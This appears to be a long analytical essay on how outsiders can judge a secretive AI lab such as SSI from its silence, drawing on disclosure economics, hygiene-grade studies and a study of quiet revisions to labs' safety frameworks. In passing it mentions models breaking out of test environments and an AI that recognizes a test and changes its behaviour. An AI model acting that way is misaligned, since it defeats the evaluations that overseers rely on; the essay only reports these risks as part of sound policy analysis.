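*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses three conditions from political theory for holding an organization to account: someone can see what it does, a competent body can demand an explanation, and that body can impose consequences. Rost compares six ways of governing AI, from court oversight of sentencing software to nuclear-style inspections, and considers labs' voluntary commitments the weakest design.

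OpenAI's treatment of its safety team did the company some harm, because Leike, one of the field's best-known safety researchers, left and joined Anthropic, a competitor. Investors were less troubled, and in October 2024, five months after OpenAI dissolved the team, they valued the company at $157 billion, almost twice its value at the start of the year.

The White House commitments carried no penalties, and nobody had to check whether companies kept them. Critics attacked Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause, but investors don't seem to have minded. CBS News described the company's share offering that November as a record. Investors may even have liked the change, since a long pause could have cost them a lot of money.

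In Klein and Leffler's model, the cheated buyers themselves stop buying. Here, members of the public lost most from a weaker promise, but they had no purchases to withhold, and customers still got a useful product. If markets don't punish companies with millions of users for weakening their promises, they are unlikely to restrain a lab that has no users.

Three cases can't show that reputation never works. Fear of bad publicity may explain some of the points that Wang and colleagues gave companies, and nobody can count the promises that labs kept because of that fear. OpenAI might also have lost more if the people who spoke to Fortune had been able to prove a clear breach.

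### Small promises with dates

SSI could build a record by making a series of small promises whose breach would be easy to prove. For example, it could promise to publish its rules for stopping a training run by March, name an outside tester by June, and publish that tester's conclusions by December.

Suppose a careful lab keeps 95 percent of such promises and a careless one keeps 70 percent. An outsider who starts with even odds should put the chance that a lab is careful at 58 percent after it keeps one promise and 82 percent after five in a row. If the lab then breaks the sixth, the chance falls to 43 percent, lower than at the start. A lab that has kept several promises therefore has a reputation to lose, even if it has never sold anything.

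These numbers depend on the assumption that careless labs slip up on small things. The patient enemy in Sobel's theory would keep all five promises, so the later ones should require more sacrifice. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) models a decision maker who may be secretly biased and an adviser who will stop giving useful information if he discovers the bias. When the possible conflict of interest is large, the best arrangement for both starts with unimportant decisions and moves on to important ones. With a larger conflict, the first decisions should be less important, and the importance of later ones should grow faster.

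A regulator could treat a new lab the same way, by allowing it slightly larger training runs each time it kept its safety promises on the previous one. Under SSI's plan, outsiders would see no small decisions before the very large one. Even with gradual permission, a careless lab would have no further permission to seek at the last step. SSI's promise about that step would need to be backed by a penalty that would hurt the company even if it no longer cared whether anyone trusted it.

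## When is silence bad news?

A lab needs years to earn a reputation, but outsiders may learn something about a lab with no record from what it declines to tell them. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) considered a seller whom buyers have never met and will never meet again. Under certain conditions, even this seller can't profit by hiding the quality of its goods, because buyers assume the worst about anything it leaves out. Milgrom (1981) proved much the same result in *Good News and Bad News*. Economists call this process unraveling.

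The result applies to verifiable disclosures, such as a diamond's weight, which a seller may withhold but anyone can check once disclosed. It does not apply to a claim like "Our safety always remains ahead", which outsiders cannot check.

### Why only the worst stays silent

In Grossman's example, a seller offers boxes that hold up to 100 apples. The label may be vague or missing, but it can't be false. A buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have written "at least three". For the same reason, the buyer should read "at least six" as exactly six.

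Suppose five labs have taken a safety test and scored 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10. Each knows its own score and can publish proof of it for free. Outsiders know the five scores but not which lab got which, and every lab wants them to think its score is as high as possible. If nobody publishes, outsiders assume that each lab has the average score, 50. The lab that scored 90 therefore publishes, which lowers the average of the other four to 40.

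| Scores of the silent labs | What outsiders assume about each | What the best of them gains by publishing |
|---|---|---|
| 90, 70, 50, 30, 10 | 50 | 40 |
| 70, 50, 30, 10 | 40 | 30 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 30, 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

Only the worst lab has no reason to speak, and its silence reveals its score as clearly as publication would.

The proof works for any list of scores. If a group of silent labs have different scores, outsiders value each lab at the group's average, which is lower than the group's best score. The lab with the best score therefore gains by publishing, so the group can't last. Silence can last only among labs that all have the lowest score.

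In Akerlof's model, sellers of the best goods leave the market because they can't prove how good those goods are. When they can prove it, they stay, and buyers can infer that sellers who offer no proof have worse goods.

The proof depends on four conditions, each of which can fail in practice. Outsiders must be able to check what a lab publishes, and publishing must have no downside for the lab. Outsiders must also know that the lab has a result and draw the right conclusion when the lab doesn't publish it.

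### When outsiders can't check the facts

If outsiders can't check the scores, all five labs will claim 90. Grossman pointed out that a seller that can't prove its product's quality may still be able to offer a warranty, and that buyers can learn from a refusal to offer one.

Suppose a car is worth 10 to its buyer if it runs and 2 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays the buyer 8 if the car breaks down, so the buyer ends up with 10 either way and will pay 10 for any car with a warranty. If good cars break down 10 percent of the time, their sellers keep 9.2 on average after paying claims. If bad cars break down half the time, their sellers keep 6. Suppose someone then offers a car for 8 with no warranty. The seller of a good car could have earned 9.2 with a warranty, so this car must be bad. A bad car without a warranty is worth only 6 on average, so the buyer should refuse.

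A lab could offer this kind of guarantee against small failures, but no lab could afford a full guarantee against a catastrophe. Outsiders therefore can't conclude much when a lab doesn't offer one.

### When publishing is expensive

Robert Verrecchia dropped the assumption that disclosure is free in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983). He had in mind companies whose figures would help their competitors. Suppose that quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that publishing proof of it costs *c*. Labs above some threshold *t* publish, and the rest stay silent. Outsiders then value a silent lab at the average of the silent group, *t*/2. A lab exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

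*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

If publishing costs 0.2, labs with a quality above 0.4 publish, and the silent labs are worth 0.2 on average. A lab with a quality of 0.39 is nearly twice as good as outsiders think, but proving it would leave the lab with only 0.19, so it stays silent. Silence is still bad news, but outsiders can no longer conclude that a silent lab is of the lowest quality.

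| Cost of publishing | Labs that stay silent | Average quality of a silent lab |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only the worst | 0 |
| 0.05 | Lowest 10% | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | Lowest 40% | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | Lowest 80% | 0.4 |
| 0.5 or more | All | 0.5 |

From a cost of 0.5 upwards, even a perfect lab gains nothing by publishing. Nobody speaks, and outsiders learn nothing from any lab's silence.

The average quality of silent labs equals the cost of publishing, as long as that cost is below 0.5. This gives every silent lab a reason to exaggerate the cost. If a lab can persuade outsiders that publishing would cost it 0.4 when the true figure is 0.05, they will value it at 0.4. Before accepting a lab's claim that secrecy protects its ideas, outsiders should therefore ask which facts would help a competitor. A rival might gain billions from the design of a new training method, but probably not from learning how many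 times a model broke out of its test environment.

### When there may be nothing to publish

A lab may also be silent because it has no results. Milgrom acknowledged that his proof assumes the buyer can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know". Ronald Dye dropped this assumption in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), and Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon developed the analysis in 1988. In their models, a company has results only with probability *p*. A company without results can't prove that it has none, so a company with bad results can pretend to have none.

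Suppose again that quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and that publishing is free. The silent group now contains all the labs without evidence, whose average quality is 1/2, and the labs with evidence of a quality below *t*, whose average is *t*/2. A lab at the threshold must be worth exactly as much as outsiders think a silent lab is worth:

*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 1/2 + *pt* × *t*/2] / [(1 − *p*) + *pt*].

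Solving for *t* gives

*t* = √(1 − *p*) / [1 + √(1 − *p*)].

| Chance that a lab has evidence | Lowest quality that labs publish, and the value of a silent lab | Chance that a silent lab is hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

If half of all labs have evidence, a silent lab is probably not hiding anything, and outsiders should lower its rating only from 0.5 to 0.41. If 99 in 100 have evidence, a silent lab is almost certainly hiding a poor result. Jung and Kwon showed that labs disclose more as outsiders become more confident that they have something to disclose.

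*Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* describes a seller whose tests are occasionally inconclusive. He announces good results but hides bad ones, letting buyers suppose that the test may have been inconclusive. Buyers allow for this, so on average they aren't fooled. But they still overrate bad products and underrate those with inconclusive tests, so hiding bad results hurts sellers who have no results to report.

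A simple remedy is to announce tests before they take place. Since 2005, leading medical journals have refused to publish most clinical trials that weren't registered before they began. A reader can look up a registered trial and see that a company ran it, even if the company never mentions the outcome. Similarly, if an AI lab announced the date and subject of each safety test in advance, outsiders could learn much more from its later silence. A lab that expected bad results would be reluctant to do this.

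A lab can also hide bad results by showing only its best ones. In a variation of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's facts, so the seller shows the most favorable. Suppose a lab has run ten tests and its readers will look at three scores. If it shows them 95, 90 and 85, they should assume that it chose its best scores and that the other seven are no higher than 85, but they can't tell how low those seven are.

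### When the strongest stay quiet

Silence can be good news. In *Too Cool for School?* (2002), Nick Feltovich, Richmond Harbaugh and Ted To describe countersignaling, in which people who could easily advertise their strengths choose not to. For instance, the newly rich may show off their money, while people from old wealthy families find this vulgar. Countersignaling can happen when outsiders have another source of information about the person.

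Suppose there are equal numbers of weak, middling and strong labs, worth 0, 6 and 10 to outsiders. A middling or strong lab can pay 0.5 for a certificate that proves it isn't weak. Outsiders also hear from former employees, who give favorable reports on 95 percent of strong labs, 40 percent of middling labs and 5 percent of weak ones. Could outsiders reasonably believe that only middling labs buy the certificate?

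If outsiders believe this, they value a certified lab at 6 whatever its former employees say. They think a silent lab is either strong or weak. After a favorable report from former employees, they think there is a 95 percent chance that the silent lab is strong, so they value it at 9.5. After an unfavorable report, they value it at 0.5.

| Lab | Average value if silent | Value with a certificate, after its cost |
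|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9.05 | 5.5 |
| Middling | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| Weak | 0.95 | Can't get one |

The strong lab stays silent and the middling lab buys the certificate, as outsiders expected. The strong lab would rather rely on its former employees, because a certificate would make it look middling.

Countersignaling needs outside evidence that can tell strong labs from weak ones. If former employees praised half of the labs in each group, silence would be worth only 5 to every lab, and a strong lab would do better with a certificate. Relying on that evidence must also be risky for middling labs. If 80 percent of them received favorable reports, silence would be worth 7.7 to a middling lab, which would then stop buying certificates too. Finally, the certificate must be too crude to distinguish strong labs from middling ones. If it could prove that a lab was strong, a strong lab would buy it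 and end up with 9.5.

A silent lab can't credibly claim that it is too good to need evidence unless someone else already has good evidence that it is safe. A lab that hardly anyone outside has examined doesn't meet that condition.

Outside evidence can replace disclosure instead of adding to it. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, better outside information can leave the receiver worse off. A sender who expects others to reveal the truth has less reason to disclose it, and the receiver may lose more information from the sender than the outside source provides.

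*Incomplete Disclosure* (2018), by Benjamin Bederson, Ginger Zhe Jin, Phillip Leslie and colleagues, found what looks like countersignaling among restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona. The county let restaurants decide whether to have their hygiene grades posted online, and only 58 percent of inspections led to a posted grade. Restaurants with worse results were generally less likely to disclose, as the theory of unraveling predicts. But among restaurants that earned an A, the cleanest were less likely to disclose than those that had barely earned it. The cleanest restaurants may have expected customers to see the cleanliness for themselves.

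### Do people read silence correctly?

Unraveling also requires receivers to notice that something is missing and ask why. A small model shows what happens if some don't. Suppose that a fraction *n* of outsiders take every silent lab to be average, worth 0.5, while the others reason correctly and value it at *t*/2. If a lab cares about the average of all their opinions, the threshold satisfies

*t* = *n*/2 + (1 − *n*)*t*/2, which gives *t* = *n*/(1 + *n*).

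If one outsider in five is naive, all labs below 1/6 stay silent. Their true average is 1/12, but outsiders' average estimate is 1/6, twice as high. Naive outsiders not only make mistakes themselves but also give these labs a reason to stay silent, which leaves careful reasoners with less information too.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested whether people treat silence as bad news in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* In their laboratory game, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely, and chose whether to show it to a receiver. Senders couldn't lie. The receiver then guessed the number and earned more for a closer guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. The receiver knew these rules, including how the sender was paid.

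If unraveling had been complete, only senders with a 1 would have stayed silent, and receivers would have guessed 1 whenever they saw no number. A receiver who learned nothing from silence would have guessed 3. In the experiment, senders showed high numbers and hid low ones. Many receivers were not skeptical enough of silence, so a sender with a low number could gain by hiding it. Senders seem to have understood this, because their expectations of receivers' guesses were accurate on average and strongly predicted how much they hid.

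Jin and colleagues also asked receivers what they believed about the hidden numbers, and many of those beliefs were too favorable, so carelessness in choosing a guess doesn't fully explain their mistake. The problem arose when receivers didn't get repeated feedback. People who see the hidden number after every round can learn that silence usually means a low one. Investors get some feedback like this, because companies' bad news tends to come out eventually. Someone judging whether a lab's silence conceals a catastrophic risk may get none until it is too late.

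Some moviegoers make a similar mistake when they fail to take missing reviews as a sign of a bad movie. Film studios sometimes refuse to show a movie to critics before it opens, usually because they expect bad reviews. In *To Review or Not to Review?* (2012), Alexander Brown, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo studied 1,303 widely released movies and estimated that withholding a movie from critics raised its American box office revenue by 20 to 30 percent. They found no such gain in foreign markets or DVD sales, where reviews were available by the time audiences chose. The studios would have gained nothing if every moviegoer had assumed that a movie without reviews was bad.

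These studies suggest that people lower their opinion of those who stay silent, but often by too little. The results can't be used to calculate how much a regulator or an investor should adjust their opinion of a silent AI lab. Professionals may be more suspicious than moviegoers, but they have fewer cases to learn from.

### What compulsory disclosure changed

If buyers always read silence correctly, forcing companies to disclose verifiable facts that are free to disclose would change nothing, because buyers would already have guessed what the silent companies were hiding. Alan Mathios tested this prediction on salad dressing in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices* (2000).

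Nutrition labels on most packaged food in the United States were voluntary until 1994, when a 1990 law made them compulsory. Mathios compared supermarket sales before and after the change. Low-fat salad dressings had generally carried labels already, while most high-fat ones had not. This is roughly what unraveling predicts, but the unlabeled dressings still varied a good deal in fat content, which shows that the unraveling had stopped early.

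Once the law required a label on every bottle, the dressings with the most fat lost market share. If shoppers had already assumed that unlabeled dressings were the fattiest, the labels would not have hurt sales of the fattiest ones. Shoppers apparently had not been suspicious enough. Their tastes may also have changed during those years, so the law may not explain the whole drop.

In 1998, Los Angeles County began issuing restaurants with cards that showed their hygiene grade, with an A for an inspection score of at least 90 out of 100. Some cities in the county required restaurants to put the card in the window, and elsewhere restaurants could choose whether to display it. Inspectors had already been scoring restaurants, but few diners saw the results.

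Jin and Leslie studied the change in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003). Inspection scores rose by about 5 percent where display was compulsory. Revenue rose by nearly 6 percent at restaurants with an A, barely rose at those with a B, and fell by about 1 percent at those with a C. They also reported that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20 percent.

The last finding has not held up. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader reexamined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), and found the same apparent improvement in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading. Southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history shortly before the cards appeared, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Higher scores don't prove that kitchens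 became cleaner either, because inspectors may hesitate to give a restaurant 89 when 90 earns it an A.

Compulsory disclosure therefore changed what people bought in both markets and probably changed what inspectors wrote down. Its effect on health is much less certain. A law requiring AI labs to publish test scores might likewise raise scores without making systems safer.

Jin and Leslie also found that scores rose almost as much where restaurants could choose whether to display their cards. Diners may have been suspicious of restaurants that didn't display one. They knew that every restaurant had a card, that displaying it was free and that the grade came from the county, so the conditions for unraveling were nearly all in place. A government could probably get much of the benefit of compulsory disclosure by giving each company a simple result and making sure everybody knows the company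 has one.

### Silence by rule and silence by choice

In all these models, senders look at their results before deciding whether to speak. If a sender decided beforehand to say nothing, whatever the results, outsiders can't learn anything about the results from its silence.

*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this difference is very large. A defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker doesn't know which. The attacker's best choice is a minor attack, which leaves the defender with a payoff of 2. The example then adds an AI adviser that knows the defender's strength, can prove it publicly, and wants to help the defender. If the defender is strong, the adviser reveals this, the attacker stays away, and the defender gets 3. But if the adviser says nothing, the attacker concludes that the defender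 is weak and launches a major attack, which leaves the defender with −10.

The defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5, even though the adviser was honest, competent and well-meaning. The adviser could have prevented this by committing in advance never to speak. Without that commitment, it would speak as soon as it learned that the defender was strong, because speaking would then raise the payoff from 2 to 3. The attacker knows this, so merely intending to stay quiet doesn't help.

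A rule of silence becomes suspicious when labs make exceptions for good news. Suppose that 100 labs each say they never publish test results, and that 70 have passed a test and 30 have failed. If they all keep to the rule, a silent lab has a 30 percent chance of having failed. The table shows how that chance rises if some of the labs that passed announce it.

| Passing labs that publish anyway | Labs still silent | Chance that a silent lab failed |
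|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% |
| One in five | 86 | 35% |
| Half | 65 | 46% |
| All | 30 | 100% |

The best test of a rule against publishing is therefore whether the lab follows it when its results are good. Outsiders should also want evidence that the lab wrote the rule down before it had any results, since a lab that has just failed a test can easily make up a rule to justify withholding the result.

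A lab's choice of disclosure rule can reveal something about the lab, even if the lab follows the rule perfectly. Suppose a careful lab expects to pass 80 percent of its safety tests and a careless one 40 percent. If both adopt a rule of silence, outsiders who can't tell them apart will expect each to pass 60 percent. The careful lab would therefore do better with a rule of publishing everything, and outsiders would then infer that the silent lab was careless. The choice of rule can unravel in the same way as the choice to publish individual results. This won't happen if publishing is expensive enough, because the careful lab may then prefer silence too.

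Even when silence reveals nothing, outsiders don't have to give the silent party the benefit of the doubt. During the Cold War, the US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that any particular ship carried nuclear weapons. It applied this rule to ships with and without them, so its refusal to answer revealed nothing about a given ship. New Zealand had decided to keep nuclear weapons out of its ports. In 1985 it refused to admit the destroyer USS Buchanan because it couldn't establish that the ship carried none.

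## What should observers infer from a product-free lab's silence?

SSI discloses almost as little about its work as the US Navy did about its nuclear weapons. It hasn't published how it trains its models, what they can do, how they performed in safety tests, or what employees may do if they see something dangerous. A careful lab has good reason to hide its training methods but hardly any to hide what its employees may do in that situation.

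### What each disclosure would give away

The table sorts some things SSI could publish by what a competitor would learn from them and what else they would cost the company.

| What SSI could publish | What a competitor would learn | Other costs to SSI |
|---|---|---|
| Its training methods | Perhaps how to build the same system | Control over who can build it |
| What its models can do | What is possible, and how close SSI is | Attention from thieves |
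| How many safety incidents it has had | Very little | Embarrassment, perhaps lawsuits |
| A release condition | Which dangers SSI expects | Freedom to ignore a failed test |
| A whistleblower policy | Nothing | Freedom to silence staff |
| Who can overrule the chief executive | Nothing | Outside pressure on those people |
| The name of an outside examiner | Nothing | Freedom to drop the examiner quietly |

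Careful and careless labs both lose a great deal if they publish their methods. Publishing a whistleblower policy has little downside for a lab except that outsiders can then hold the lab to it, which a careless lab minds more than a careful one does.

Thinking Machines Lab, another neolab, published a simple release condition without revealing any research. When it launched Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, it said it would publish the model's weights only after outside safety testing, according to The Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. As reported, the condition was weak, because the company expected to publish the weights a week later and didn't say what test result would stop it.

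Safe Superintelligence (SSI) mentions no whistleblower policy, board powers, release condition or outside examiner in its public statement. 凤凰网 reports that for most of two years, the company's website held little besides that statement and a recruitment link. SSI may have good internal rules on all of these, but outsiders can't check them or notice if they change.

SSI is also missing from the best-known voluntary commitments. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, as Jackson and colleagues recount, but that was in May 2024, a month before SSI existed. Nvidia and a few others joined over the following year, but SSI did not. SSI has not signed the White House commitments either, although they were still open after Sutskever founded the company, and Apple joined them in July 2024. It was also not on the first list of signatories to the EU's Code of Practice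 in August 2025. Its absence is weak evidence of carelessness, because these commitments mostly suit companies that release models.

### How far should silence move an opinion?

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab is equally likely to be careful or careless. Suppose also that 80 out of 100 careful labs hide their training methods, and 90 out of 100 careless labs do. If the lab hides its methods, the chance that it is careful falls only from 50 percent to 47 percent (80/170), so the outsider has learned almost nothing.

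Now suppose that 30 of the careful labs and 80 of the careless ones withhold their whistleblower policy. A lab that withholds it has a 30/110, or 27 percent, probability of being careful. That is a large change, and it comes from withholding a document from which competitors would learn nothing.

A lab may withhold both its methods and its whistleblower policy. If labs make the two decisions independently, 24 careful labs and 72 careless ones withhold both, so the chance that such a lab is careful is 25 percent. Once an outsider has noticed the missing whistleblower policy, secrecy about methods lowers that chance by only two points.

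SSI's statement lacks a whistleblower policy, board powers, a release condition and an examiner. Counting these as four separate pieces of evidence would exaggerate the evidence, because a single decision to publish nothing could explain them all. If the rates were 30 and 80 percent for each omission and the decisions were independent, the chance that SSI is careful would fall to 2 percent, which is far more certainty than the evidence supports.

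A better model includes labs that publish nothing on principle. Suppose these make up a quarter of careful labs and half of careless ones. The rest decide separately on each item, and any given item is withheld by 7 percent of the careful ones and 60 percent of the careless ones. Each item is then missing at about 30 percent of careful labs and 80 percent of careless ones, as before. But 25 percent of careful labs and 56 percent of careless ones withhold all four items, so the chance that a completely silent lab is careful is 31 percent, and the three additional silences add no evidence of carelessness beyond the first.

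### Nobody has measured the rates

All these rates are guesses. Only the ratio between them matters, and the answer changes a lot with it.

| Careful labs that stay silent | Careless labs that stay silent | Chance that a silent lab is careful |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 11% |
| 30% | 80% | 27% |
| 60% | 80% | 43% |
| 80% | 92% | 47% |
| 90% | 70% | 56% |

The last row might apply to a dangerous method, since careful labs may be more afraid than careless ones to publish it. In that case, silence would be weak evidence that a lab is careful.

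The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting opinion, so two people can respond correctly to the same silence and still disagree. Suppose 30 percent of careful labs and 80 percent of other labs would stay silent. Someone who thought there was an 80 percent chance that SSI was careful should lower it to 60 percent, while someone who started at 20 percent should lower it to about 9 percent.

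Some evidence on how often AI companies publish whistleblower policies suggests that 27 percent is too low. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, graded seven AI developers in its AI Safety Index, and only OpenAI had published its full policy. If about 86 percent of developers withhold the policy, careful ones can't be withholding it only 30 percent of the time unless they are rare. Withholding rates of 80 percent for careful developers and 92 percent for the others would fit the index better, and they give 47 percent, the same as for hidden methods. Seven companies are a small sample, and some may have published their policies since.

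When nearly every lab is silent, outsiders can't learn much from any one lab's silence, whatever the reasons for it. Suppose that 95 of 100 labs are silent, and that 50 of the 100 are careful. At most five careful labs have published, so at least 45 of the silent ones are careful. The chance that a silent lab is careful is therefore between 45/95 and 50/95, or 47 and 53 percent.

When silence is less common, observers can't judge the silent labs from an overall count alone. Slightly more than half of the 29 neolabs that Singh describes had published code, and the rest could in principle all be careful or all be careless. To learn anything from their silence, observers would have to find out which kind of lab publishes code, perhaps by comparing the share that published among labs that later had accidents with the share among labs that didn't.

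The rates will also change as labs copy each other. Hindustan Times' *AI 'doomsday' debate* reported that OpenAI agreed to match Anthropic's promise on embedded evaluators. If naming an examiner becomes normal among careful labs, a lab that names none will look worse than it did in 2024, even if its behavior hasn't changed.

### A company that was secretive from the start

Sutskever argued for withholding research long before SSI existed. In a January 2016 email that OpenAI later made public, he wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that "it's totally OK to not share the science". He was responding to an article warning that open publication could help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware build an unsafe AI. But he also thought sharing everything was the right short-term strategy because it helped recruitment, so safety was not his only consideration.

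Because SSI was secretive before it had any results, outsiders can't infer that it is hiding bad ones. They would have much more reason to suspect a lab that published its safety tests for two years and then stopped. Suppose that good and bad results are equally common, and that 10 percent of labs with good results stop publishing, compared with 60 percent of labs with bad ones. A lab that stops then has an 86 percent chance of having bad results. For a lab that has never published, the chance stays at 50 percent.

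SSI made a small exception to its silence for good news when it announced on X that its research was worth scaling (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). It has announced nothing comparable about safety. This difference is a weak reason for suspicion, because the post contained no results and a company has to say something when it accepts a large investment.

A lab's early decision to be secretive still reveals something about the lab. SSI's founders could have kept their research secret and published a whistleblower policy on the first day, before they had any results to hide. They didn't, which is evidence about how willing they are to let others check them. Founders of a very small company may not have thought of it, but that excuse is weaker for a company with over 50 employees and $8 billion.

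### Does secrecy protect the public?

Physicists faced a similar question in 1940, when Leo Szilard persuaded colleagues at Columbia University not to publish measurements showing that very pure graphite could be used in a nuclear reactor. German physicists relied on misleading measurements of their own and chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Historians disagree about how much the American silence contributed to that choice, but it may have slowed German work on a bomb.

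People who defend SSI's secrecy can make the same argument. If the company has found a cheaper way to build very powerful AI, publishing it could let dozens of less careful developers catch up. Keeping it secret would also force some competitors to spend years finding the method themselves, which gives everyone more time to prepare. In *AI #197* (December 2026), thezvi discusses recent advances in breaking encryption. He expects AI to gain other abilities that nobody planned for, and thinks some could have terrifying consequences if closed American models didn't have a large lead.

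On the other hand, nobody outside a secretive lab can correct its mistakes. Rost describes COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its maker treated the method as a trade secret, so the Wisconsin Supreme Court couldn't verify it. Researchers later found that COMPAS did only slightly better than untrained volunteers. They could test it because courts were using it on real people, which left a record that SSI's models don't.

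Insiders may also make the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that everyone at a lab has overlooked a serious flaw because they all share an assumption. Hiring more people who share that assumption doesn't change the chance, but an outsider who would notice the flaw half the time cuts it to 10 percent.

Even with full access to SSI's methods, outsiders might be unable to tell whether its system was safe. Rost argues that disclosure can end the kind of secrecy that surrounded COMPAS, but does not solve the problem of an AI that recognizes a test and changes its behavior.

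Secrecy may also make rivals less careful. In the game between two labs described earlier, a lab takes care only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. If a rival initially saw a 60 percent chance that SSI was careful, and assumed that a whistleblower policy would be missing at 30 percent of careful labs and 80 percent of careless ones, it would lower its estimate to 36 percent after noticing that SSI's was missing, and would cut corners. If it assumed rates of 80 and 92 percent instead, its estimate would fall only to 57 percent and it would continue to take care.

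The argument for hiding a method from competitors doesn't justify hiding everything from everyone. Szilard kept the graphite results out of the journals, but he had already helped warn President Roosevelt about the possibility of a bomb. SSI could likewise keep its methods secret from competitors while letting an examiner or a government check its safety work, as it let NVIDIA see its research. It is not publicly known whether SSI has told any government about its research.

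### When published promises change quietly

A lab that publishes a safety policy can become silent again when it changes the policy. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the University of Oxford, measured how often this happens, using the 43 public versions of 12 AI developers' safety frameworks. In a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a developer says how it will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release.

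Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions, commitment by commitment. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the developer would disclose, or what would follow from a bad result. Material changes therefore include replacing "will" with "may" but not correcting typos.

The study classified each material change by what someone would learn about it from reading only the developer's own account of the revision. A change was announced if the account said that a particular commitment had become weaker, partially announced if it said only that some procedures had changed, and silent if it said neither.

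Developers published some account of eight of the revisions. These eight contained 392 material changes, of which the developers announced 140, partially announced 134 and left out 118. The share of silent changes was 64 percent under the strict measure, which counts partial announcements as silent, and 30 percent under the lenient measure, which doesn't. The table shows some of the revisions.

| Revision | Material changes | Silent, strict measure | Silent, lenient measure |
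|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta version to version 2 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| All eight revisions | 392 | 64% | 30% |

xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of them. Counting its nearly 90 changes as silent would raise the strict figure to about 71 percent.

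About three quarters of developers' changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated a commitment. Under the strict measure, developers made 70 percent of the weakenings silently, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. The silent share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight revisions.

Google DeepMind had set one of its thresholds at AI that substantially accelerated research, for example to twice the earlier rate. It removed the figure while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to keep giving outside researchers and governments access, but the new version left this to OpenAI's discretion, and the company did not include the change among the 12 items in its list of changes. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause in version 3.0, it explained that change at length but did not mention that it had also dropped a commitment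 to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

Zhu does not conclude that the developers meant to deceive anyone. The people who write a list of changes may simply remember the improvements they worked on. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, though not for version 3.0, its largest. Readers of those copies still have to work out which edits matter.

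The exact percentages are less certain than they look. A version of Anthropic's Claude did the first round of coding. Zhu then decided 244 of the 710 entries individually and accepted the rest after checking a sample. Later checks also used Claude models, which could make the same errors as the first, and no second person coded the documents independently. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study.

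Two newer Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on which changes the developers had announced fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, which affects the strict figure but not the lenient one, so the lenient figure of 30 percent is more reliable. On the same sample, the strict rate was 52 and 55 percent by the two models' coding and 58 percent by Zhu's.

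Counting a whole section of a document as one change lowers the strict rate from 64 to 49 percent and the lenient rate to 20 percent. The study also has no comparison with other industries, so nobody knows whether these rates are unusually high.

Nobody can calculate such a rate for SSI, which has no published framework to revise. That shouldn't count in its favor, because a company that makes no commitments can't break or weaken them. Anthropic and OpenAI look bad in this study partly because they published enough for someone to catch them.

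### Which laws reach a lab that sells nothing?

California's SB 53 has required some developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law covers companies that have "trained or initiated the training" of a large enough model, so a company can be covered without releasing anything. But the strongest duties apply only to companies with high revenue.

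The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A *large* frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of companies that control it or that it controls. SSI has no revenue, according to Dina. Even if interest counted, 4 percent on $8 billion is only $320 million.

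| Duty under SB 53 | Who has it | Does it reach SSI now? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and justify changes to it | Large frontier developers | No |
| Regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | No |
| Publish basic facts about a model when deploying it | All frontier developers | Not until it deploys one |
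| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Only if it has begun a large enough training run |
| Make no materially false statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Same condition |
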